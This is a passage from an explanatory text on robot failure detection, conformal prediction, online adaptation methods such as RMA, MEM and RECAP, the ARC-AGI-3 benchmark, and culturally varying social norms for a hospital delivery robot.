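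Seligmann and colleagues therefore compare each plan with the one before it. Suppose a robot plans 50 commands and executes 25 before planning again. The 25 unused commands cover the same moments as the first 25 in the new plan. The monitor averages the differences between the planned hand positions and divides by the extent of the movement, so that a centimetre counts for more in slow, precise work. It then smooths the result:

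scoreₜ = 0.9 × scoreₜ₋₁ + 0.1 × disagreementₜ

If the score starts at 0, a single disagreement of 1 raises it only to 0.1, while ten in a row raise it to about 0.65, so a robot can change its plan once without triggering an alarm.

VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either the distance or the disagreement between plans is too high. Disagreement worked well when robots made jerky movements, and distance worked well when they kept repeating a failed action. The researchers conclude that only the combination was reliable across tasks. In their simulated tests, though, disagreement alone averaged slightly higher than the combination on a standard measure of detection accuracy, at 0.96 against 0.94 for X-VLA and 0.75 against 0.72 for π0.5. Adding distance in those tests mainly made alarms for X-VLA come earlier.

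A robot that is consistently wrong can pass both checks. Seligmann and colleagues mention robots that confidently stop or ignore an instruction. The simulated arm that reached for the salad dressing regardless of the request is a likely example, since it moved smoothly through a scene it had seen in training. A vision-language model given the video and the request might catch this error, but it may be too slow. When Park and colleagues tried one as a monitor, each check took 2.3 seconds, compared with a thousandth of a second for their own detector.

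### Learning to predict failure

Engineers can also train a second, much smaller network on examples of failure. To build SAFE, researchers ran VLAs on many tasks, recorded the last-layer features throughout each run, and labelled the run as a success or a failure. They then trained the small network to turn the features recorded up to any point in a run into a score that stays low in successful runs and rises in failed ones. The robot raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold.

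The method depends on failures in different tasks having something in common. When the researchers plotted π0-FAST's features, those from failing runs fell into the same region whatever the task. A detector trained on spilled cups might therefore also detect dropped trays.

The researchers tested SAFE, a failure detector, on tasks kept out of its training. They measured how often a randomly chosen failed run scored higher than a randomly chosen successful one, where 50% is chance. On unseen tasks in simulation, the better version of SAFE averaged 78.0%, and the best rival, which used a feature distance, averaged 73.9%. But methods based on planned actions beat SAFE on unseen tasks for two of the four combinations of model and benchmark.

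SAFE's training labels contain a systematic error. If a robot grasps a carrot properly and then drops it beside the bowl, the whole run counts as a failure, so the network learns to treat the good grasp as a sign of failure. Park and colleagues' detector, Hide-and-Seek, uses the same labels, but its training requires only that the highest score in a failed run exceed the highest score in a successful one. It then finds the sharpest rise within the failed run and pushes the average score after that point above the average before it. On a real robot arm, Hide-and-Seek achieved a balanced accuracy of 91.4% and 97.2% on two groups of unseen tasks, compared with 79.7% and 87.8% for the better version of SAFE.

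Balanced accuracy counts an alarm as correct even if it comes after the robot's mistake. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, count an alarm only if it comes no later than the mistake. They train their detector, VLA-TuG, on the part of each failed run before the mistake and discard the rest. Their main score runs from 0 to 100, and a detector that flagged successful and failed runs equally often would get at most 20. When the test tasks required an unfamiliar skill, VLA-TuG scored 39.0 and the LSTM version of SAFE scored 30.1. On an unseen task with a real robot, the two detectors scored 25.8 and 25.1. Predicting a failure on a new task is evidently much harder than detecting one that has already happened.

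### Conformal prediction

Each of these monitors outputs a number, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it is too high. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method for setting such thresholds from examples. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) used it in KnowNo, a system that decides when a robot should ask a person a question. In the paper's example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter.

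A language model first lists four possible next steps, and KnowNo adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model then gives each option a probability. These probabilities may be badly overconfident, so the researchers check them against a calibration set of N earlier situations in which people have marked the right answer. For each situation, they calculate a *nonconformity score*:

κ = 1 − (the probability that the model gave to the right answer)

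They put the scores in order and take the k-th smallest as the threshold q̂, where ε is the error rate they will tolerate:

k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

In a new situation x, the robot keeps every option y to which the model gives a high enough probability p(y | x):

C(x) = {y : p(y | x) ≥ 1 − q̂}

If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks.

Suppose there are 19 calibration situations and ε is 10%, so k is 18. If the 18th smallest score is 0.72, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.28. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.31, both stay in the set, so the robot asks which one the person meant. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.90, only that bowl stays in the set, so the robot goes ahead without asking.

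The method guarantees that the set contains the right answer with a probability of at least 1 − ε:

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − ε

This follows from ranking the new situation's score together with the 19 old ones. If the situations are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they might have occurred is equally probable, the new score is equally likely to have any of the 20 ranks. At 18 of those ranks, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the right answer is in the set. This holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, although poor probabilities produce larger sets and more questions.

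This argument may not hold in the new hospital. If staff there make requests that the model handles badly, right answers will get lower probabilities than they did during calibration, so the new scores will tend to be higher than the old ones. The set may then contain the right answer far less than 90% of the time. Even when situations are exchangeable, the guarantee is an average over all of them. If one situation in 100 is novel, a robot could leave the right answer out in every novel situation and still meet a 90% target overall.

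### Robots that ask for help

In Ren and colleagues' experiments, KnowNo reached the intended success rates while needing 10% to 24% less help than other methods. The guarantee of success assumes that people answer correctly and that the robot can carry out whatever they choose. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) casts doubt on the first assumption and looks for questions that people can answer easily. Other researchers have tried to distinguish ambiguous requests from difficult ones, according to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026).

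A robot should respond differently to an unclear request and to a task it cannot do. If it can reach both wards, asking which one is meant solves the problem, but no answer will help if it cannot open the door. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) therefore have the robot draw ten plans from its policy and predict the outcome of each. A vision-language model describes the outcomes in words and compares them with the request, and "none of the above" is always an option. Conformal prediction then selects the plausible options. The robot acts if only one plan remains and asks a question if several options remain. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take control and demonstrate the movement.

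One of Yuan and colleagues' instructions was to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side". If all ten plans the model is judging lead to the right-hand hole, it tends to choose that hole with great confidence and overlook the possibility that the user is left-handed. Yuan and colleagues reduce this overconfidence by having the model list what the user might mean before it judges the plans.

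With this method, a person had to steer the robot for about 5% of the steps in the block task, compared with 26% when the robot asked for help because several policies disagreed. In a task with a cup, the figures were 6% and 16%. Yuan and colleagues ran only 40 trials per task, and they count each question as a single step, which favours their method. Still, the results support the objection that varied plans are a poor reason to call for help.

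### Guarantees for failure detectors

SAFE uses conformal prediction to limit false alarms. It records how the failure score develops in successful runs and sets a threshold for each moment, so that at most a chosen share of new successful runs will ever cross it. The limit has to apply to the whole run because, with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of 20 independent checks, 64% of successful runs would trigger at least one. The limit doesn't cover missed failures, so even a detector that never raises an alarm would meet it.

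VLA-TuG's threshold must limit both false alarms and late or missed detections. If the calibration data cannot support both limits, the procedure returns no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 test runs, depending on the limits. In the remaining runs, both limits held on familiar tasks. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of those runs, compared with at most 21% of runs for two standard methods.

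The comparison probably makes VLA-TuG look somewhat better than it is, because it leaves out the runs in which calibration was hardest. Refusing to set a threshold is still useful, because a hospital then learns before delivery that the detector cannot meet its requirements. Podolinsky and colleagues acknowledge that 14 runs are too few to estimate rates precisely and that the formal guarantee does not extend to unseen tasks.

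### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 in 100 of the situations a robot meets is novel. Its detector catches 95% of the novel ones and raises a false alarm in 5% of the familiar ones. Out of 10,000 situations, 100 are novel and 95 of these cause an alarm. Of the 9,900 familiar situations, 495 also cause an alarm. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are real, or about 16%. Bayes' rule gives the same result, with π for the share of novel situations, TPR for the share of these that the detector catches and FPR for its false-alarm rate:

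P(novel | alarm) = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR) = 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495) ≈ 0.16

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to just under 1%.

A porter who answered every alarm would make about five wasted trips for each useful one. The porter could reasonably expect the next alarm to be false, and respond slowly or turn the sound off. If the porter ignored half of the alarms at random, the hospital would benefit from the detector in fewer than half of the novel situations, even though its official detection rate remained 95%.

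Failures are common in published tests, which can hide how many of a detector's alarms would be false if failures were rare. In Park and colleagues' experiments on a real robot, more than a third of all runs failed. Podolinsky and colleagues calculate that at least 58% to 71% of VLA-TuG's alarms should be real, but their false-alarm limits start at 10%. If only 1 run in 100 failed, and a detector raised false alarms on 10% of successful runs, only about 9% of its alarms would be real even if it caught every failure.

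Requiring two detectors to agree would reduce false alarms. If each had the rates in the example and they erred independently, about 78% of joint alarms would be real, but the share of novel situations missed would rise from 5% to nearly 10%. Real detectors rarely err independently, since the same glare on the floor can mislead both. VLA-FAIL instead raises an alarm when either of its signals is high, so it catches more failures but also raises more false alarms.

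### Choosing a response

The best response depends on what the robot is doing and who is nearby.

| Response | When it helps | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The robot needs more time to look or plan again | It may still make the mistake, only later |
| Stop | Standing still is safe | It may block a route or drop what it is holding up |
| Ask | It can carry out each option but cannot tell which one the person wants | The person may be absent or may answer wrongly |
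| Hand over | A person can do what the robot cannot | The person needs time to understand the situation |
| Switch to a simpler controller | Engineers have verified that controller for the current conditions | Conditions may lie outside those they assumed |

A robot can combine these responses so that it interrupts people less often. The delivery robot could slow down at every alarm, which delays it by a few seconds, and call a porter only if the alarm persists. Knowing the likely type of failure also helps. VLA-TuG sorts failures into ten types, such as a missed grasp or a lack of progress, and can narrow a predicted failure to three of them, so the robot could choose the response that suits the most dangerous of the three. In one demonstration, the system paused an arm that was about to miss a mushroom, shifted it towards the mushroom and let the VLA continue. Podolinsky and colleagues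 did not measure how often such corrections work.

Stopping isn't always safe, even for a machine on wheels. A hospital delivery robot that stops in front of a lift could delay a patient on the way to surgery. For an aircraft in flight, stopping can be the most dangerous response. A fixed-wing drone needs forward speed to stay up, so a rule that cut its motor at every alarm would make it crash even when the alarm was false. A drone with several rotors can hover, but only until its battery runs down, and a strong wind may push it into a building before then. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe how designers should specify a drone's behaviour in situations beyond its training as an open problem.

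One option is to hand control to a simple autopilot that keeps the wings level and follows a prearranged route to a landing site. Engineers can analyse this autopilot thoroughly because it does so little. Any proof that it is safe still rests on assumptions, such as a maximum wind speed and working sensors, which the unusual situation may violate. The switch must also happen while the autopilot can still recover, so if it needs three seconds to level the aircraft, an alarm one second before impact is too late.

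### Why these monitors miss concept shift

A detector computes a score from each input and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a fixed threshold, so how often it raises alarms depends only on the distribution of inputs, P(x). Concept shift in its standard form changes which responses are correct but leaves P(x) unchanged. The detector therefore raises alarms as often as before, however many of the robot's responses have become wrong. Feature distance and disagreement between networks have the same limitation, because both depend only on the inputs and on networks whose weights have not changed.

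When the delivery robot meets a nurse who expects it to stop against the wall, the corridor looks familiar and the robot's successive plans agree. A system like KnowNo might assign a probability of 0.97 to rolling on slowly, keep only that option and not ask for help. Its calibration set would not prevent this, because situations paired with their right answers must be exchangeable between the calibration set and the new setting, and the right answers in the set came from the first city.

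A failure detector can still catch the failure a moment later, when the nurse steps back or frowns. Her reaction helps only if the detector was trained on such reactions, labelled as signs of failure. Many people will step aside and say nothing, which gives the detector no usable signal.

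## Changing behaviour during use

A nurse who steps back or frowns gives the delivery robot information that its training recordings lacked. The robot could use this information to change course immediately, store it for the rest of the shift, or save it as training data for a later version of its network. These forms of online adaptation differ in how quickly they take effect, whether they survive a restart, and how easily someone can undo them.

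| What changes | Typical time | After a restart | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An estimate of current conditions | Fractions of a second | Lost, but soon rebuilt | New readings replace it |
| Predictions about stored behaviours | About a minute | Kept if the robot saves them | Restore the original predictions |
| Memory of the current task | Seconds to minutes | Lost | Clear it |
| Long-term memory | Days or longer | Kept | Delete entries, although conclusions drawn from them may remain |
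| A small network added to the policy | Minutes to hours of practice | Kept | Remove it |
| The weights of the whole policy | Hours or longer | Kept | Return to an earlier version, or retrain without the faulty data |

### Inferring load and terrain from recent movements

A walking robot that steps onto a slippery floor has no time to collect data and retrain. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) developed rapid motor adaptation (*RMA*), which lets a four-legged robot with no camera adjust within a second.

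The researchers trained it in simulation, where they could tell the policy about its surroundings. They described these in 17 numbers, e, which covered the load and its position, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. A small network μ compressed them into eight numbers, z. The policy π then used z, the current state of the body x and the previous action to choose the next action a:

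z_t = μ(e_t)

a_t = π(x_t, a_t−1, z_t)

Both networks learned together through reinforcement learning, so z came to encode how the robot should change its walk to suit the conditions.

Outside the simulation, nobody can supply e. But when a motor tries to move a leg, the actual movement differs from the intended one in a way that depends on the load and the ground. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained another network, φ, to estimate z from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

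ẑ_t = φ(x_t−50, …, x_t−1, a_t−50, …, a_t−1)

The simulation provided the correct z, so training only had to reduce the squared error in φ's estimates. The simulated robot walked using these estimates, which were poor at first, so φ also learned from stumbles. On the real robot, φ updated its estimate 10 times a second, while the policy output joint positions 100 times a second.

In simulated tests, the robot succeeded 73.5% of the time with φ, 52.1% without it, and 76.2% when given the true z. A version that tried to estimate the physical quantities themselves succeeded 56.5% of the time. The robot can evidently adapt its walking to a load without estimating the load's weight in kilograms. The real robot carried up to 12 kg, although the loads in training went no higher than 6 kg. With plastic covers on its feet, it also crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. In one plotted run, the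 estimate changed when the robot began to slip and stayed changed while the floor remained slippery.

Many of the indoor comparisons on the real robot used only five trials each. The method also depends on what the designers chose to vary in simulation, because φ learns to recognise only the effects of those changes. It could not represent a request to walk more quietly at night, for example. But its mistakes are short-lived, because each estimate uses only the last half-second of readings.

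### Searching a stored map of gaits

A robot that loses a leg may need an entirely different gait. Engineers traditionally gave robots sensors to diagnose damage and a contingency plan for each diagnosis, which doesn't help with damage that nobody foresaw. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) instead had a damaged robot search a large stock of gaits for one that still worked, without diagnosing the damage.

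The robot had six legs, and each gait depended on 36 numbers. A standard search over all 36 found no gait that worked. The researchers therefore classified gaits by the share of time each leg spends on the ground, with five possible values per leg, which gives 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. Before the robot was damaged, a program simulated millions of gaits and stored the fastest it could find for each combination. The resulting map contained about 13,000 gaits and their predicted speeds.

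If the robot later notices that it has slowed down, it goes through a loop:

1. It selects a gait that the map predicts will be fast, or one whose speed is still uncertain.
2. It tries the gait and measures its speed.
3. It corrects the prediction for that gait and adjusts the predictions for similar gaits.
4. It stops if the measured speed is more than 90% of the best speed now predicted for any gait. Otherwise it tries another.

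Suppose the best predicted speed is 0.30 metres per second, but that gait relies on a broken leg and reaches only 0.05. This failure also lowers the predictions for similar gaits, which can rule out a whole family of them, and the best remaining prediction is 0.24. If the next gait reaches 0.22, the search ends, because that is more than 90% of 0.24 (0.216).

With four kinds of damage, including two missing legs, the robot needed a median of eight trials and 66 seconds to find a new gait. Its new gaits had median speeds of 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second. A standard gait designed by hand moved the intact robot at 0.24 metres per second, but the damaged one at only 0.03 to 0.05. Unlike the controller built from an enormous table, this robot had no stored response to a missing leg and had to discover which of its gaits still worked.

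After engineers replace the leg, the robot may go on limping unless they also restore the original map. It searches only when its performance drops, and a repair does not make it slower. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Single-Shot Diagnosis and Adaptation in Damaged Robots* (2019) describes a later variant of the method that also learns a model of the damaged robot and uses it to plan each action.

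### Memory in vision-language-action models

Both of these robots only had to walk. A VLA that cleans a kitchen must also remember which steps it has completed. But Mehta and colleagues note that some policies use only the current observation. Physical Intelligence's π0.6 was one such policy. If such a robot fails to pick up a chopstick, it sees nearly the same scene as before and is likely to repeat the mistake.

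Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *MEM*, added two kinds of memory to π0.6. A video memory holds up to 54 seconds of recent camera images, so the robot can remember an object that its own arm is hiding. A written note covers up to 15 minutes and records events such as having put a plate in a cabinet. Two policies use these memories:

π_HL(l′, m′ | o, m, g)

π_LL(a | o_recent, l′, g)

The high-level policy π_HL receives the current observation o, the current note m and the overall goal g. It produces the next subtask l′ and an updated note m′. The low-level policy π_LL receives the recent observations, the subtask and the goal, and produces the movements a.

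The robot must react within a few hundred milliseconds, which limits how much video it can process. If a network compares every patch of every image with every other, the number of comparisons grows with n²K², where n is the number of patches per image and K is the number of images. Torne and colleagues instead compare each patch only with the others in its image and with the patches at the same position in earlier images. The number of comparisons then grows with Kn² + nK². With 1,000 patches per image and 18 images, this reduces it from 324 million to about 18 million.

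The note also has to stay short, both to save time and to resemble what the policy saw in training. Torne and colleagues tried keeping a plain list of all previous subtasks, which worked much worse. People rarely fail in the training demonstrations, so "pick up bowl" usually appears once in the list. A robot in use may fail three times and add the same line three times. The policy has hardly seen such lists, so the memory itself can become out-of-distribution. MEM's high-level policy learns to leave out failed attempts and unnecessary details. Physical Intelligence also warns of "causal confusion", in which memory strengthens misleading correlations in the training data. For instance, a policy may learn to copy its previous action instead of responding to the scene.

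Without memory, π0.6 often did no better than chance on tasks that required it. It chose the right drawer out of four about 25% of the time and correctly decided whether to add another scoop of coffee 50% of the time. With both memories, the robot was far more reliable at setting out the ingredients for a recipe or cleaning a kitchen, and removing either memory reduced its success.

MEM can also help a robot change its approach after a failure. The researchers tested this with chopsticks on a table of unusual height and with fridges whose doors gave no clear sign of which way they opened. They trained the robot on recordings in which a failed attempt preceded a successful one, and kept the failure in its memory during training. The version with memory was much better at switching to a different grasp or direction than a version without memory trained on the same recordings. As in RMA, the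 weights stay fixed, and recent movements provide information that the current observation does not.

All of this disappears when the episode ends. Torne and colleagues leave longer memory, lasting weeks or years, to future work. In a later talk, *Short and Long-Term Memory as an Essential Ingredient for Long-Horizon Manipulation*, Torne (2026) still listed adaptation within an episode among the things that need improvement.

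*MEMORA* (2026) describes a more permanent memory with separate stores for places, for objects and their condition, for past activities, and for conclusions drawn from repeated experience, such as routines and preferences. It tests the memory on 45 hours of first-person video, checking separately whether it is accurate and whether it helps with planning. A hospital could read and delete individual entries in such a memory, which it cannot do with a network's weights. But deleting the record of one unusual morning would not necessarily remove a preference the system inferred from it.

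### ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a test of how well an AI system learns in an unfamiliar environment. The system plays turn-based games without instructions or a stated goal, so it has to try actions, work out what they do, and infer what counts as winning. An early version had six games with eight to ten levels each, and every new level introduced new rules, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025).

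A system can sometimes win such a game by trying nearly everything. In the early version, the time limits allowed up to 96,000 actions per game, so the number of actions served as a tiebreaker between systems that completed the same number of levels. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the plan to score the full benchmark by comparing how efficiently people and AI systems use their actions. The idea is that a system that has understood the rules needs fewer actions.

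People can solve every environment in the test. The leading AI systems scored below 1% when it came out in March 2026, but later models have scored far higher.

A score also depends on the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model, carries out the model's moves and manages what information the model still has from earlier turns. If the harness drops the early turns, the model may have to work out the same rule again.

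Testing every model with the same harness makes the comparison fairer. A harness built for one model shows how well that model performs with a memory system suited to it, which is closer to what a buyer would want to know if the product included that system.

The early version included three public games for developers to practise on, and training on similar games would prepare a model for the kinds of rules it would encounter. This preparation is legitimate, much like a map of gaits, but it makes a high score weaker evidence of how the model would perform in environments that do not resemble games, such as a hospital ward.

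### Does adaptation in context count as learning?

A language model normally has the same weights after working out the rules of a game as before, and so does a robot that changes its grasp after dropping a chopstick. One can argue that neither has learned anything, because the rule π in the formula π(a | h, c) stays the same and only the history h grows. MEM's engineers had also shown the robot how to recover from failed attempts on fridge doors, so it may only have been choosing among responses it already had. Everything it found out also disappears when the episode ends.

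The fact that a change disappears is a weak argument against calling it learning. If a power cut erased a night's changes to a robot's weights, we would say that the robot had learned something and then lost it. Whether the weights change is not a good criterion either. Cully and colleagues' robot stores its discoveries as corrected predictions about gaits rather than as changed weights, and it seems natural to say that it has learned to walk with a leg missing.

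A more useful question is how much of the solution came from the episode itself. RMA estimates eight numbers from recent movements, and its designers decided beforehand which kinds of condition to vary, so it resembles measuring more than learning. A model playing a new game is learning in the ordinary sense, however briefly the learning lasts. Its training may have taught it what games are generally like, but it has to work out the particular rules and the goal by playing.

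MEM's fridge doors are somewhere in between. A test could use a fridge whose door slides upwards, if no training recording contains one. If the robot failed several times, opened the door, and then opened it again on the first try while the earlier attempts were still in memory, it would have learned something not in its training. If it kept alternating between left and right, it would only be choosing between known options.

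Whether a system learns during a test affects how its success rate should be interpreted. A robot that opens an unfamiliar door on its first attempt has generalised, while one that succeeds on its fifth may have learned from the first four. If testers let a robot keep its memory between attempts and report only an average, they mix the two abilities.

### Practice that changes the weights

Experience that should last beyond an episode can be stored in a network's weights. People can supply some of this experience in words, as they did when they coached π0.7 with the air fryer, but a robot can also practise. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence introduced RECAP, a method that uses a robot's own attempts to train its whole VLA (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π∗0.6*).

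The robot first attempts a task many times while people mark each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. A second network, the *value function* V, then learns to predict how many more steps the robot needs to succeed. Each step costs 1 point and a failure costs many, so V is roughly minus the number of steps remaining. From this, the researchers calculate the *advantage* A of an action, which measures whether things went better than expected over the next N steps, with r for the points at each step:

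A = (r_t + … + r_t+N−1) + V(o_t+N) − V(o_t)

Suppose the value function predicts 400 remaining steps, and after 50 steps it predicts 300. The advantage is −50 − 300 + 400 = 50, so the robot is 50 steps ahead of the original prediction. If it fumbles and the prediction instead rises to 420, the advantage is −50 − 420 + 400 = −70. The researchers label an action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise, but they always label human corrections positive. They retrain the VLA with these labels and ask it for positive actions, much as π0.7's users ask for "quality 5".

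The method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on making espresso and folding varied laundry. It can also remove a specific fault. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot folded a T-shirt with the collar facing up 97% of the time, without any human corrections. The method requires considerable human work, since people have to judge the attempts, correct mistakes and reset the scene.

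RECAP updates the robot between batches of attempts, not while it works. In each round, Amin and colleagues start again from the original pretrained model and train it on all the data collected for the task so far. They found this helped avoid drift over repeated rounds. Starting again also makes mistakes easier to undo, because engineers can delete a faulty recording and repeat the training. If each version were built on the last, the effects of that recording could persist in all later versions.

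Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, a later method from the same company, change much less of the system. They first adapt the VLA to the task with 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations and then freeze its weights. An added network compresses the VLA's internal features into a short list of numbers, the "RL token". Two small networks learn from this summary while the robot practises. The *critic* Q estimates how well a planned movement will turn out, and the *actor* revises the movement ã that the VLA proposes. The actor learns to choose a movement a that minimises

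−Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖²

where x is the RL token together with information about the robot's body. The first term rewards movements that the critic rates highly, and the second penalises departures from the VLA's proposal. A larger β keeps the robot closer to its original behaviour. When the researchers set β to zero, performance fell more than with any other change they tried, because the actor then had to search among all possible movements.

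The robot practised four precise tasks: driving a screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a charger and a network cable. Each required between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data, not counting resets and other overhead. Success on a difficult screw task rose from 20% to 65%, and the robot completed the hardest part of some tasks up to three times faster. With the network cable, half of its final attempts were faster than every human demonstration. When the plug didn't go in at first, the robot pressed and wiggled it, which none of the demonstrations had shown.

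Because the VLA is frozen, engineers can get it back unchanged by removing the two small networks. Freezing it also protects its other skills from catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network is trained on new data. But freezing does not make the newly learned behaviour safe. Wiggling a plug harder is a good way to fit it into a network port but a bad way to fit a connector on a patient's drip, and a reward based only on success would be the same in both cases.

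### Fast and slow learning rates

A system that adapts has to decide how much a new case should count. One simple rule moves an estimate p part of the way towards each new observation y:

p_new = p + α(y − p)

The *learning rate* α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the delivery robot estimates p, the share of people who want it to stop when they meet it in a corridor. For each person, y is 1 if they want it to stop and 0 if they would rather it kept going. The robot stops whenever p is above 0.5. Its estimate from the first city is 0.1, but everyone in the new hospital wants it to stop.

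| People met so far | p with α = 0.5 | p with α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.52 |

The fast learner offends one person before it changes its behaviour, and the slow learner offends six.

The fast learner does worse in a hospital where one person in ten wants the robot to stop. A single 1 always lifts its estimate above 0.5 and a single 0 always brings it back below, so it does what the last person wanted. It is wrong whenever two successive people differ, which happens with a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. The slow learner nearly always rolls on and is wrong about 10% of the time. The fast learner therefore makes almost twice as many mistakes, because unrepresentative cases mislead it.

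No single rate is best in both hospitals, but designers can let temporary changes happen quickly and require more evidence for lasting ones. RMA can reasonably react to half a second of slipping because its estimate is easily replaced. RECAP collects hundreds of attempts before it changes any weights, and even that may not be enough. When Amin and colleagues trained a robot to assemble boxes, the number completed per hour fell after the first round and doubled only after the second, when the robot had more data.

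Adjusting slowly helps only against random variation. If annoyed people complain and everyone else says nothing, the robot's sample is biased, and more of the same data will reinforce the wrong answer. To correct the bias, the hospital would have to ask some of the people who didn't complain.

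## Why the right social behaviour depends on culture

Many of the hospital's staff could say at once how a delivery robot should pass them in a corridor, even if nobody has written the rule down. They would be describing a *social norm*, a rule of conduct that people in a group follow because they expect others to follow it and to want them to follow it too.

### The parts of a social norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri divides the idea of a social norm into parts that researchers can check separately. For example, the rule that people in a corridor step aside for a patient's bed is a social norm among hospital staff if enough of them know the rule and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough colleagues step aside (an *empirical expectation*) and that enough colleagues think they ought to (a *normative expectation*). Some people comply only if they also expect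 a sanction, such as a sharp remark for blocking the way.

These conditions distinguish norms from other reasons for acting in a regular way.

| | Why someone does it | If everyone else stopped caring | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | They have done it many times | They would probably carry on | A porter always uses the same lift |
| Personal taste | They like it | They would carry on | A nurse likes to stand well away from machines |
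| Law | An authority requires it and can enforce it | It would still be in force | Fire exits must stay clear |
| Social norm | They expect others to do it and to want it of them | They would have less reason to continue | Staff step aside for a bed |

One act can have several of these causes. A visitor who keeps a metre and a half from the robot may dislike machines, but if the whole queue keeps that distance and glares at anyone who moves closer, the visitor is also following a norm. Greetings depend even more on expectations, since the same nod to a stranger can be polite in one building and odd in another.

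A norm consists partly of beliefs about other people, so it can exist even when hardly anyone follows it. Suppose everyone on a hospital ward thinks staff should whisper at night, but each talks because they have heard the others talking. A robot that copied them would talk at full volume, and the staff would still think it rude.

The robot has to act as people expect a robot to act, but it doesn't need expectations of its own. People may expect different things of robots than of one another. Where robots are new, people may not have settled expectations of them.

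### From local expectations to an unseen error

The difficulty with the nurse in the corridor can take the form of an argument:

1. The right act in a social encounter depends on what people there expect.
2. These expectations vary from place to place.
3. Two encounters can look the same to the robot even though the expectations differ.
4. Therefore, a policy that is right in one place can be wrong in another, with no sign of this in its inputs.

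Let x be what the robot observes, y the right response, and g what the person it meets expects. Then

P(y | x) = Σ_g P(y | x, g) P(g | x)

If the images carry no information about g, then P(g | x) equals P(g), the share of people with each expectation. Suppose 5% of staff in the first city expect a machine to stop, compared with 90% in the new hospital. Rolling on slowly is then right 95% of the time in the first city and 10% in the new hospital. If the camera images have the same distribution in both places, only P(y | x) has changed, so this is concept shift.

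P(y | x, g) is the same in both hospitals, because the robot should stop for a person who expects it to stop in either one. If the robot could observe g, it would therefore face only a covariate shift, in which the proportions of each kind of person change.

The premise that the right act depends on local expectations has limits. A robot must not drive over someone's foot, whatever people expect. Local expectations can also be unfair. If staff expect a robot to give way to doctors but not to cleaners, a robot that does so follows the norm but may be acting wrongly. The premise is most convincing for manners, where people mind mainly because the robot did not do what they expected. People do seem to care about a robot's manners. *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (2018), a position paper, cites a study in which people preferred a robot that respected four basic social conventions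 as it moved around over one that did not.

The evidence that social expectations vary between cultures is sometimes weaker than it looks. Marchesi, Roselli and Wykowska (2021) write in *Cultural Values, but not Nationality, Predict Social Inclusion of Robots* that cultural background affects the distance people keep from robots. But they cite a 1991 article, "Proxemic and haptic behavior in three European countries", which is about how people stand near and touch each other.

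Encounters that call for different behaviour can look the same in a single camera image, but other information could help a robot tell them apart. Signs, uniforms and spoken language provide clues, and an engineer can tell the robot which country it is in. How much that helps depends on how well the country predicts what people expect. The new hospital's glossy floor might even trigger an OOD alarm, but the alarm would not indicate that the robot's manners were wrong. The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion, that the inputs may show that something has changed without showing which response has become wrong.

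### Comparing people's reactions across countries

Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, showed people in Germany and Japan one picture of a cleaning robot, had them read about an encounter with it in the street, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how far they would accept such robots in their city. Among those who passed an attention check, the average rating was 5.74 for the 176 people in Germany and 5.44 for the 169 in Japan. If the two populations did not differ, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 4.5% of the time.

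To judge the size of such a gap, statisticians divide it by the typical spread of the ratings. The result is called Cohen's d:

d = (5.74 − 5.44) / √((1.52² + 1.25²) / 2) ≈ 0.22

This effect is small. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen German participant would be more accepting than a randomly chosen Japanese participant about 56% of the time (50% would mean no difference). Even this gap is uncertain, because Zeng and colleagues compared the countries on 21 measures and don't mention correcting for the number of tests. A strict correction would lower the significance threshold from 5% to about 0.24%, but some larger differences would still be significant. For example, Japanese participants rated the robot as more emotionally threatening, averaging 3.19 compared with 2.38 in Germany (d ≈ 0.55).

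These results contradict the popular belief that people in Japan love robots. An earlier comparison that Zeng and colleagues cite also found lower acceptance in Japan than in Germany, so a designer who relied on the stereotype would have guessed wrong.

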